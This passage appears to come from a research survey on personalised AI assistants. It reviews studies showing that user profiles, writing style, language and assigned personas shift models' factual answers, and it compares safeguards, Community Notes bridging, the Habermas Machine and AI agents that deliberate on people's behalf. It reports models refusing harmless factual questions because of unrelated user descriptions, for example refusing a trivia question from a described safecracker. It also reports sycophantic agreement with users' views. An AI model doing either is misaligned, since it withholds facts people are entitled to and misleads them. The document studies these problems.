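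Averaged over all 12 combinations of model and personalisation method, the results were:

| Version | Personal questions correct | Factual questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, no repair | 36.0% | 24.3% |
| Soft steering | 36.0% | 28.7% |
| Hard steering | 30.6% | 79.4% |
| Mixed steering | 34.7% | 78.9% |

Mixed steering recovers most of the facts but lowers accuracy on personal questions by 1.3 points, and by 3.6 points in the worst case. It also recovered 7.0 of the 10.5 points that the simulated students had lost. If the repaired teachers kept the same concise instructions, this suggests that the history itself caused some of the loss.

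Soft steering hardly helps with facts, so most of the benefit comes from deciding when to ignore the user's history. When Sun and colleagues replaced the classifier with random guesses in a Llama model that used retrieved conversations, the average of its personal and factual scores fell from 57.6% to 31.0%. Replacing the steering direction with a random one lowered the average only to 52.4%. Using an ordinary classifier to leave the history out of the prompt for factual questions might therefore work about as well, but the main comparison doesn't include this method.

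The method has other drawbacks. To calculate v, the system has to process the question both with and without the history. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, so if the model is closed, only the company that runs it could use the method. The researchers also tuned the threshold and strength for each combination.

A more basic problem is that PFQABench separates personal questions from factual ones, while real users mix them. The café owner might ask, "Wages are 45% of my costs, so what would a 10% rise in the minimum wage do to my café?" The assistant needs her history to know her costs but has to ignore that history when it reports research on jobs. Removing the whole shift would lose the information about her costs, while leaving it in place could distort how the assistant reports the research.

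### Which descriptions of a user do harm?

A single sentence about the user can also change the answer. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, put such sentences in front of factual questions from five existing tests. Some descriptions fitted the question, such as a trainee in biological rhythms who asks about a pioneer of that field. Others were unrelated, such as an aspiring shipbroker who asks the same thing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the six models:

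| Model and test | No description | Fitting description | Unrelated description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, biomedical research | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, biomedical research | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, trivia | 87.6 | 85.5 | 60.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trivia | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.3 |

Unrelated descriptions significantly lowered all six models' accuracy on the biomedical questions. On a set of expert-level multiple-choice science questions, neither kind of description significantly changed any model's accuracy.

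Fitting descriptions raised accuracy on the biomedical questions for most models, and significantly for three. Part of this gain may come from hints, because the tested models wrote the fitting descriptions after seeing the question. For a question about where a German scientist studied medicine, one description mentioned research at German universities, which narrows the answer. The improvement therefore doesn't show that a model knows more when it talks to an expert.

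The researchers also varied individual user traits. On a test of short, difficult factual questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 31.5% to 14.5% when the user seemed to believe anything, and to 16.0% when the user seemed to doubt everything. A description suggesting a very low reading level reduced its score on the expert science questions from 54.7% to 48.5%. Expertise had less consistent effects. On the biomedical questions, the model did slightly better for a user with little authority than when no user was described.

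Akpinar and colleagues analysed 2,000 cases in which adding an unrelated description of the user changed whether the answer was correct. In 868, the model claimed not to know something it had answered for an anonymous user. In 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to that user, and in 65 it refused on ethical grounds. (A case could fall into several categories.) For example, when a user described as a safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, one model refused to help with illegal activities instead of answering "Greece".

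Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from refusals, so fewer users received false answers than you might assume from the percentages. A refusal still leaves one person without a fact that another gets. These models are also several generations old, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already much steadier than Claude 3 Sonnet on most of the tests.

A simple instruction to act as an objective question-answering assistant and give accurate, clear and concise answers reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. With the instruction, unrelated descriptions changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the short factual questions by only 0.3%, compared with 22% without it. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the change shrank from 89% to 58%. All the results in the table include this instruction.

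### Clues in how people write

Deleting the profile doesn't make a user anonymous, because her writing also contains clues to her identity. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) added a new question to the end of each conversation in the PRISM dataset and compared how two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, answered people from different groups. The questions were about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, and the correct answer never depended on the user's identity. The study measured whether answers were consistent across groups, not whether they were correct.

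Llama 3 gave Black and White users significantly different answers to a little under half of the medical questions. The models' answers on politically charged facts leaned more conservative for older users and more liberal for younger ones. Both models also recommended lower salaries for non-White applicants than for equally qualified White applicants.

"Significantly different" answers can still be very similar here, because a test on thousands of conversations can detect tiny changes. The average shifts that Kearney and colleagues plot for gender and ethnicity are small, mostly no larger than about 0.1 in log-odds. A shift of 0.1 would move a 50% chance of answering "yes" by about 2.5 percentage points. Kearney and colleagues also picked the medical and legal questions that each model was least sure about, where a small influence has the most effect.

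The conversations differed in subject as well as style. If older participants talked about religion more often, a model may have reacted to that subject rather than to their writing style. The cause hardly matters to a user who gets a different answer, but a developer needs to know it, because rewriting the last question in neutral English would not change the earlier conversation.

The language of the question has a much larger effect. Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, report results from MMLU-ProX, a benchmark that tests models on the same exam-style questions in many languages. The best models got 80.7% right in English, 58.6% in Wolof and 57.0% in Yoruba. They also report about 70% for English and 40% for Swahili, which may come from a different version of the benchmark, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

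The first set of figures implies that if an English speaker and a Yoruba speaker asked the same questions, only one of them would get the right answer on at least 23.7% of them. This could rise to 62% if the errors in the two languages hardly overlapped. Some small models scored as low as 0.6% in African languages, far worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test, so they probably failed to produce usable answers.

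Yoruba speakers get these answers because the model is worse in their language, not because anyone tailored the answers to them, so deleting their profiles wouldn't help. An assistant could work out the facts in its strongest language and then translate them, but this could introduce translation errors and would do little for facts recorded mainly in Yoruba.

### When the model plays a partisan

Assigning the model a persona creates a different risk. People often judge evidence by whether it supports the conclusion they want (motivated reasoning), and the model might imitate this. For example, an assistant speaking as a union organiser might play down a sound study of job losses.

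Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested whether models show motivated reasoning without a persona. They repeated four political experiments with ten models; the original studies had involved 8,558 people. In one, people read about a 2007 energy law, and those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. No model's responses correlated strongly with the human ones across the conditions of any experiment, and the highest correlation was 0.53. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave too few usable answers to be included in any of the four comparisons.

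The models departed from the human pattern, but their judgments of the evidence weren't reliable. Pate and colleagues found that a model's opinion of a policy didn't always match its own ratings of the arguments for and against it.

Results for models with personas are less reassuring. Pate et al. cite two 2025 studies, by Dash et al. and Cho et al., in which traits such as a political affiliation or an occupation biased models in ways that resembled motivated reasoning. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Gupta et al. in which assigned personas substantially changed performance on reasoning tasks. A persona can therefore affect more than tone, but these results don't show how often it would change a claim about the minimum wage.

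Developers could test this by giving the union organiser and business lobbyist personas two versions of the same study, one showing large job losses and one showing none, and asking each persona to rate the method. If the organiser rates the method higher in the version with no job losses, the study's conclusion is influencing the rating. A safer design would have the model assess the evidence before it adopts any persona.

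Users may not discount what a partisan persona tells them. In the two experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people discussed true and false political headlines with chatbots that had been given a political ideology. The conversations changed participants' trust in both kinds of headline, whether or not the chatbot shared their politics. The political distance between chatbot and participant mattered only for headlines that were far from the participant's views. So if a persona distorts a fact, people who don't share its politics may believe the distortion too.

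### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy can change the facts even when a chatbot isn't told to personalise. Ghosh and colleagues report that sycophantic chatbots in a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues endorsed users' beliefs and opinions almost 50% more often than other people did when judging the same situation.

A model can be sycophantic towards the views a user states or the views it assumes she holds. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, using 450 US policy dilemmas. For each dilemma, they wrote a short news item with evidence for both sides. They then asked 13 models to comment on it when the user revealed nothing, a political identity, an opinion, or both. Three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The researchers measured how far each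 score moved from the score for a user who revealed nothing.

Some models changed their answers more in response to stated opinions, and others more in response to identity labels. A developer who tests only one could miss a serious problem with the other. When users revealed both, the combined shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

The researchers also gave five of the models left-wing, centrist or right-wing personas of their own. The personas changed where the comments started on the scale but did little to stop them from moving towards the user, so a centrist persona is not a safeguard against sycophancy. The instruction that Akpinar and colleagues tested worked better, but it applied to factual questions, while Fu and colleagues asked for opinions on a news item. An opinion may legitimately take the user's values into account, so a shift in political tone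 doesn't by itself prove that the facts changed.

### True facts, differently chosen

An assistant can give two users different pictures of the world without saying anything false. In one of the news items that Fu and colleagues wrote, stricter air-quality rules led to 22% more investment in renewable energy projects and 12% higher compliance costs for manufacturers. Comments that gave a progressive only the first figure and a conservative only the second would pass any accuracy test. The researchers therefore had their judges flag comments that presented one side's facts and omitted the other's. This check works because the news item determines in advance which facts a balanced comment should include.

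In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in open questions. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 subjects, such as gun control and housing costs, and repeated each request for 100 invented Americans with different ages, jobs and education. They converted each response into a numerical representation of its meaning and measured how similar the responses were, with 1 as the maximum, but didn't check whether the facts were true.

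Average similarity was 0.86. Grok 4 was the most consistent model, at 0.91, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least, at 0.67. Responses were most similar on the US trade deficit (0.92) and least similar on housing costs (0.82). Banyas and colleagues use the overall average as their benchmark, but a score above it shows only that a model is more consistent than the other models are on average.

The most revealing example is the question of whether the US–Mexico border is secure. Qwen3-Max opened some responses with facts about border enforcement and others with geography, such as the border's length. The people who got enforcement facts averaged 39 years old and about half were women, while those who got geography averaged 21 and 64% were women. Both openings could be accurate, but only the enforcement facts are relevant to whether the border is secure.

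The similarity score also picks up style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler responses, comparing border documents to a library card, and this lowered its score even though a simpler explanation can contain the same facts. To reduce this problem, the researchers also compared the names of organisations and other entities in the responses, using:

overlap = names in both responses / names in either response

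The same formula works for facts or sources. If two users each get five facts and three are the same, the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43.

The researchers also had each model answer one question 100 times for the same person, to separate adaptation from chance. The meaning of the answers varied more between people than across these repeated answers for 20 of the 25 models. The names mentioned varied more between people for only 14 models, which is about what coin tosses would produce. The comparison covered only one person and one subject, genetically modified food, so it is weak evidence about the other 14 subjects. The result fits the researchers' view that models mostly change their emphasis while mentioning many of the same things.

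A change of emphasis can mislead users about a contested claim, so testers need to list the claims that every answer should contain and check the answer each user gets against that list.

### Comparing the safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to remove clues about the user before the assistant answers a factual question. Akpinar and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. Fu and colleagues mention self-blinding, a related proposal by Christian and Mazor (2026). FPPS does something similar inside the model, while the objectivity instruction leaves the clues in place and directs the model to ignore them.

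Some details about the user have to stay, though. An assistant that doesn't know a dishwasher lives in Seattle can't tell her the right minimum wage. A reasonable rule is to keep a detail only if changing it would change the correct answer. Her city passes this test, but her politics and her views on low pay don't.

Developers can also train a model to be consistent. One way is to minimise:

−log P(correct answer | question, profile) + λ · KL(answers with the profile ‖ answers without it)

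The first part of the formula rewards correct answers, and the second penalises the model when the user's profile changes the probabilities of its answers. Without the first part, a model that told everyone the wage was $15 would not be penalised. Developers would apply the formula only to questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user, since it would otherwise remove useful personalisation. Akpinar and colleagues propose training on questions with user descriptions attached. Developers could add real conversations, which Kearney and colleagues used in their tests, to cover clues about users in the way they write.

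A company can also show users what it personalised. The assistant might write, "I used your job and your stated priority," with a button that shows the answer for a user with no profile. The café owner could then see a difference she would otherwise miss. But few users may press the button, and the company can't list clues it doesn't know the model used. In the experiments with deliberately biased chatbots described earlier, participants who recognised the bias were no less affected by it. Disclosure can help expose errors, but it shouldn't be the only protection against them.

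The remaining option extends the shared factual summary proposed earlier for multi-persona screens. The assistant fixes a common set of sourced claims before it applies any persona or profile. In principle, this covers the most routes:

| Safeguard | Stored history or profile | Clues in the writing | One-sided selection of facts | Tested in the studies above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove clues | Yes | Only if the assistant also rewrites the conversation | Partly | Related methods only |
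| Train for consistency | Yes | If the training includes such clues | If the training compares whole answers | No, proposed |
| Show what was personalised | Makes it visible | No | Only if users compare answers | No |
| Fix common claims first | Yes | If the claims come from a neutral question | Yes, for the claims on the list | No |

### A common set of claims for Seattle

For the minimum-wage question, the last of these safeguards could work as follows:

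1. The assistant reduces the user's message to a neutral question: "What is Seattle's minimum wage, and what do studies show about the effects of raising it?" It keeps the city and date but not the user's job or opinion.
2. It searches for sources using only that question. This order matters because, as the comparison of GPT and Grok on US elections showed, the choice of search terms can determine what evidence a model finds.
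3. It writes a list of claims with their sources, and marks which are settled, which are contested and which every answer must include.
4. Only then does it load the user's profile and write an answer in terms of her priorities.
5. A separate check compares the answer with the list. It rejects an answer that contradicts a claim, omits a required one or expresses more confidence than the list allows.

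The list might look like this:

| Claim | Status | Source | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum is $21.30 an hour in 2026 | Settled | Seattle Office of Labor Standards | Yes |
| It rises every year with local inflation | Settled | Seattle Office of Labor Standards | Yes |
| Economists disagree about job losses, with estimates from almost none to sizeable | The disagreement is settled, the size of the losses is not | Economic Policy Institute; Neumark and Shirley | Yes |
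| One recent paper found larger losses in restaurants | Contested | Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez | Yes, for anyone who asks about restaurants |

The dishwasher might then read, "If low pay matters most to you, a faster rise looks worthwhile. The minimum is $21.30 and already rises with inflation. Economists disagree about job losses. Their estimates range from almost none to sizeable, and one recent paper found larger losses in restaurants." The café owner's answer would begin, "If the survival of small firms matters most to you, a faster rise looks risky," and continue with the same facts.

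The restaurant estimate shows why the required claims have to be set in advance. An assistant that tailored its evidence to each user might mention the estimate only to the café owner, because it supports her side. But the dishwasher could lose her job, so she needs it at least as much.

The list doesn't prevent every kind of slant. The assistant could put the restaurant losses in the first sentence of its answer to the café owner and the last sentence of its answer to the dishwasher, and both answers would pass. As with the shared summary, any mistake, such as an out-of-date wage each January, would reach every user, and whoever writes the list can shape every answer.

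The Stanford voter guide came close to such a system, but its experiment didn't test whether different users received the same facts. Researchers could test this with existing methods by putting the Seattle question to an assistant under 100 profiles, with and without the list, and counting wrong figures, missing claims and differences in confidence. The profiles should include users who write in other languages and users who state an opinion first. Researchers should also repeat the question under each profile to distinguish adaptation from chance variation.

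## How can divided groups agree without silencing minorities?

Shared facts and a fair list of views may be enough for a resident who only wants advice. But sometimes an assistant has to act for several people at once, or follow one rule for everybody. Suppose the café owner and her staff share an assistant that draws up the rota. It can describe what each of them thinks of clopening, but it has to publish one set of shifts that everyone will have to work.

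Today's assistants are poorly designed for helping divided groups agree. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed for one person that came to involve more, such as a smart-home assistant in a household that disagrees about the temperature. Standard chat formats put all human input under a single "user" role, and in group conversations assistants sometimes merge several people's beliefs or attribute one person's words to another. An objection from one worker, such as a dishwasher, could be lost this way before anyone considers it.

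In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) argue that assistants that take actions need an explicit way to end a disagreement, such as a vote, an arbitrator or a rule for passing the decision to a person. They propose designs but don't test them. A simple majority vote would settle a shift rota, but if the same two people lost every vote, they would get the worst shifts every week. Researchers have therefore looked for options that opposing groups can both accept.

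### Ranking by agreement across camps

Bridging means ranking statements by support across groups that usually disagree, not by total support. Its best-known use is Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) launched as Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write notes that correct a misleading post or add context, and rate each other's notes. An algorithm then selects which notes to show under the post. All readers see the same note, so the algorithm has to select one text for people who disagree.

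Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the rating model. It predicts how rater u will rate note n:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The overall mean, μ, reflects how readily raters call notes helpful, i_u is this rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's quality. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. Each has a position on a scale, and the product of the two positions is positive if they are on the same side of zero. The system learns these positions from the ratings alone, without asking raters which party they support. Only i_n determines whether a note is displayed.

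Suppose 80 raters from one camp and 20 from another rate two notes. Everyone in the larger camp approves of note X and nobody in the smaller camp does, while 70% of each camp approve of note Y. All raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), μ is 0.3, and earlier ratings have placed the larger camp at +1 and the smaller at −1. The model then has to fit these averages:

Note X: 0.3 + i + f = 1 and 0.3 + i − f = 0, so i = 0.2 and f = 0.5

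Note Y: 0.3 + i + f = 0.7 and 0.3 + i − f = 0.7, so i = 0.4 and f = 0

| | Note X | Note Y |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the larger camp | 100% | 70% |
| Approval in the smaller camp | 0% | 70% |
| Average approval | 80% | 70% |
| Quality score, i_n | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Averaging ranks X first, but bridging ranks Y first because the model attributes much of X's support to viewpoint. The two camps have equal influence on the bridging score because they are equally far from zero, even though one is four times as large. Bridging differs from max-min aggregation, which is based only on the worst-off group. A note approved by all of the larger camp and half of the smaller one would score 0.45 under bridging and beat Y, but max-min would rank Y higher.

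In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to be displayed, so Y would just qualify. The real system is stricter than this example because it penalises large values, and it penalises quality scores five times as heavily as positions on the scale. With these penalties added and the rest of the example unchanged, the scores fall to about 0.17 for X and 0.33 for Y, and a note would need about 79% approval in each camp to appear. Wojcik and colleagues made the system strict because they considered displaying a bad note worse than leaving out a good one.

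### Do the notes work?

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, showed misleading posts to random samples of its users, with or without a note. In a survey in December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the bridging model were 41% less likely to agree with the post's main claim than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by a supermajority of raters, the figure was 22%. Republicans found the bridging model's choices about ten percentage points more helpful than notes chosen in simpler ways, and Democrats found them about three points more helpful.

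In a larger survey in April 2022, the reduction in agreement was 26%. This is probably the safer estimate, because the researchers had used the December survey to choose among algorithms, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. But the April survey included some notes that scored too low for display, so displayed notes could have a larger effect. When Twitter showed notes to a random group of users during normal use, those users were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the annotated posts. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with about half of Republicans.

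*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies of the notes. Allen and colleagues checked notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and judged 97% of them entirely accurate. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average.

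A note doesn't help people who saw the post before the note appeared, so delay matters. Volunteers have to notice the post, write a note and wait for enough ratings. X gives AI note writers lists of posts that users have flagged. In June 2026, half of the posts on the most selective list were more than ten hours old when they reached it. The median age was about three hours on the broadest list, which requires less evidence that a post is misleading.

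### A true note that one camp rejects

An accuracy rate of 97% doesn't measure how many accurate notes the system kept from readers. Suppose note X says that Seattle's minimum wage is $21.30 an hour, and the smaller camp believes the rumour that the city has abolished it. The ratings would be the same as before, and X would again score only 0.2. The model gives a note the same score whether a camp rejects it because it is insulting or because it is true and unwelcome. A false note can also pass if both camps believe the same mistake.

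Miller and colleagues report that about 10% of human-written notes with enough ratings are rated helpful and 9% not helpful, which leaves roughly 81% undecided. Many of the undecided notes are probably unnecessary or badly written, but some may be accurate notes that one camp disliked.

Like max-min, bridging therefore needs a separate check of settled facts. Bridging is more useful for choosing how to word those facts, since Wojcik and colleagues point out that readers may dismiss a well-sourced note because it sounds combative. The smaller camp could then reject a sneering version of the sentence but couldn't remove the figure.

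### Minorities off the main axis

The 2022 model places everyone on a single scale. Wojcik and colleagues left out a second scale because it reduced prediction error only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.073, though they expected to add more scales as the number of contributors grew. Average error is a poor guide to whether another scale is needed, because a small group can disagree with everyone else without changing the average much.

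Suppose 10% of each camp work night shifts, and they all reject a note on restaurant hours that everyone else approves of. Approval is 90% in both camps, so the note scores 0.6 and easily beats Y. Bridging protected the minority of 20 people in the first example because they disagreed along the main political divide, but it does not protect these ten night-shift workers, whose disagreement is about something else.

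The system's screening of raters could make this worse. It first gave notes provisional labels, then excluded raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar rule for people who wrote poor notes, this removed about half of all raters and ratings. The aim was to keep out careless or hostile contributors, but a night-shift worker who kept rejecting notes that both camps liked would look just like one of them and could be excluded too.

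Polis, an online discussion tool, offers a partial remedy. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, as in Goldberg and colleagues' example of a conversation about Seattle's move to a $15 minimum wage. Polis groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that have support in every group. If night-shift workers formed a group, a statement they all rejected would no longer look like common ground. But Polis can only identify them as a group if somebody submits statements about shifts, on which their votes differ from other people's.

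### When AI writes the notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only humans rate them. X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for its owner, built the largest of these writers. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time.

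The number of helpful notes per day has risen 86% since AI writers arrived. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at X may have contributed. Human writers are still necessary, since 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI-written note.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested a different AI writer on the platform. About 13% of the AI's notes were rated helpful, compared with 18% of human notes, but only 1.1% were rated not helpful, compared with 4.1% of human notes. The AI submitted notes later than people did, so its notes received fewer ratings. Because the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings, the comparison probably understates the AI's performance.

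X's own note writer drafts several notes for a post and discards those that a model trained on past ratings predicts will do badly. After submitting a note, it checks the ratings every minute and may delete the note after as few as three ratings. X also lets writers with a higher success rate submit more notes per day. The success rate is the share of notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A writer with a rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500.

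These measures save volunteers' time, but they also make AI writers less likely to submit accurate notes that one camp will reject. When people wrote all the notes, raters would have seen such a note. Now an AI writer may never submit it, or may withdraw it after a few hostile ratings. A human volunteer can still write it, but will get less help from AI on the posts where the two camps disagree most.

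### The Habermas Machine

Community Notes chooses among texts that others have written. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that writes the common text itself. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher. It works like this:

1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
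2. A language model writes many candidate statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. A personalised reward model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election. The group then ranks the leading candidates itself, and the same rule picks a winner.
5. Participants privately criticise the winner. The system uses their critiques to write revised statements, and the group ranks these and finally chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

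The simulated election used the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs and picks the one that beats all the others, if there is one. It also prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all the candidates.

The rule gives a minority no special protection. Suppose three of five residents rank a faster rise first, a phased rise second and no change last, while the other two rank them in the opposite order. The faster rise wins because it beats each of the other options 3–2. But if a critique from the café owner persuades one of the three to put the phased rise first, that option wins by the same margins. A minority can therefore affect the result only by persuading someone or by getting its concerns into the drafts.

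Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, 75 groups compared its statements with those of human mediators, who had received training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. These were longer (about 126 words versus 105), but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's.

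Participants preferred the revised statements to the originals 64–68% of the time. They might have valued the revisions just because they had worked on them, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements ignored the critiques. Statements that used the critiques still did better. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when people only read each other's opinions.

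The results for minorities are mixed. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minorities more than their share. But Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, points out that participants' own opinions tended to move towards the majority position. That shift could reflect good arguments or a wish to fit in, and a developer who measured only the text of the statements would miss it.

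Critics also question whether consensus should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. A system that searches for the statement most people will endorse could end an argument before the participants understand what they disagree about.

Sharoff describes a survey in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They hadn't seen what such a system produces, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away, the group's statement can misrepresent the public even if it is fair to everyone who took part.

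An AI mediator can also fail the people it is meant to protect. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups worked on two business decisions. When an AI posted its own counterarguments, members who disagreed with the majority felt less marginalised and more satisfied. When the AI instead reworded their private messages and mixed them with its own arguments to hide who had written them, they participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The majority had dismissed the messages as machine-written. A dishwasher who objects to the rota through an assistant might avoid her boss's anger only because the boss ignores the objection.

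### Sending an agent instead

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back for the next round. Low and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, argue that human attention therefore limits how far such systems can grow, and propose AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a similar idea with 746 people in the United States. Each participant helped divide budgets among four priorities on AI policy topics, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Everyone tried three procedures in random order:

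| Procedure | What the participant did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated the budget with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, and an agent debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, and one AI wrote the budget | 6.1 |

Most people preferred to take part themselves, but they rated the agents about as fair as direct discussion and generally felt that their agent had represented them accurately. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, which matches a questionnaire that participants filled in after each procedure. But in the direct comparison in the table, the agents closed 0.8 of 1.5 points, or just over half.

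"Direct discussion" meant discussion with AI agents, not with other people. Some participants found it hard to keep up with the agents, which may have made sending an agent instead more attractive. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't experienced.

People who stayed out of the debate shifted their preferred budgets by 13.9 percentage points on average, slightly less than the 15.4 after direct discussion. A café owner who sends an agent to argue about shifts may get a fair result without ever hearing why closing at night and opening the next morning exhausts her staff.

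A separate experiment measured which agents got their way in 5,947 debates among simulated people. Influence was the similarity between the budget a person wanted and the one the group adopted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the absolute differences

If a person wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group splits it 25/25/25/25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the similarity is 80. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later in each round. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference to its influence.

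In the human study, participants with less cooperative agents also liked being represented more, and one with a placid agent complained that it had been "steamrolled". So people have two reasons to make their agents stubborn. If everyone did so, nobody would gain an advantage, and the agents might struggle to reach any compromise. Until then, people who write better instructions or can afford a better model will have more say. This would probably disadvantage many minorities, including people who aren't fluent in the model's strongest language. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same limited number of turns, but they haven't tested this.

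### Agreement that decides nothing

Anthis and colleagues had first asked simulated people to agree on written policies for governing swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents taking part already agreed, and the people they represented were easily satisfied. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another. Those first discussions involved only language models, and real people might have argued for longer. The researchers cite a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings during a debate.

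Human groups can also agree on statements that are too vague to guide a decision. For example, 95% of each camp might approve of the statement "Seattle should support low-paid workers without harming small businesses." With μ at 0.3, it would get a bridging score of 0.65, higher than every note discussed above. But the city council couldn't use it to decide whether to adopt a $25 minimum wage, and an assistant couldn't act on it.

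Asking each camp what the statement commits the city to can show whether they agree on more than the wording. If the dishwasher expects $25 an hour next year and the café owner expects no change, they have agreed only on the words. A statement that an assistant is supposed to follow should therefore include an amount, a date and who pays, just as a rota names who works each shift.

Once a proposal is this specific, it may no longer have enough support in both camps. Community Notes can then display nothing, but doing nothing is rarely neutral for an assistant that has to act. If the café's staff can't agree on a new rota and the assistant repeats the old one, those who prefer the old one get what they want. Similarly, if Seattle's residents can't agree on a faster rise, the present rule stays, as its supporters wanted.

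People who share an assistant should therefore agree in advance on what it will do when they disagree. For the rota, the assistant could rotate the early shifts until the staff agree. Or it could give the owner and the staff the two drafts with the broadest support, attach the objections to each, and let each objector decide whether to sign.

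## Who decides what counts as a fact or a legitimate view?

A café's staff can agree on a rule for breaking a deadlock over shifts, but they can't change the minimum wage by agreement. For most users, the company that trains an AI assistant decides which claims it treats as settled, which it treats as open, and which views it presents as legitimate. Governments have started to intervene, and the public has had a small say.

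### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. The company published a new version on 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it reorganises the rules around five values, such as faithfulness to human intent. The chain of command, which ranks instructions, matters more for this question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier one and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) set it out as follows:

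| Level of a rule | Who can override it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | Developers, by explicit instruction |
| User | Developers and users, by explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Developers and users, even by implication |

Objectivity is a user-level rule, which means users can override it. By default, a model should answer factual questions from the evidence and give the most emphasis to the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should give context without taking a side. But it should say that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery, are wrong.

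A user can ask for an argument from any point on the spectrum of opinion, but the model shouldn't assume she wants one. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version forbids a model to infer this from what it thinks the user would like to hear. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a self-described committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court ruling. The model should still give her both sides' arguments unless she explicitly asks for a partisan view. This rule is similar to factual invariance, but it applies to arguments as well as facts.

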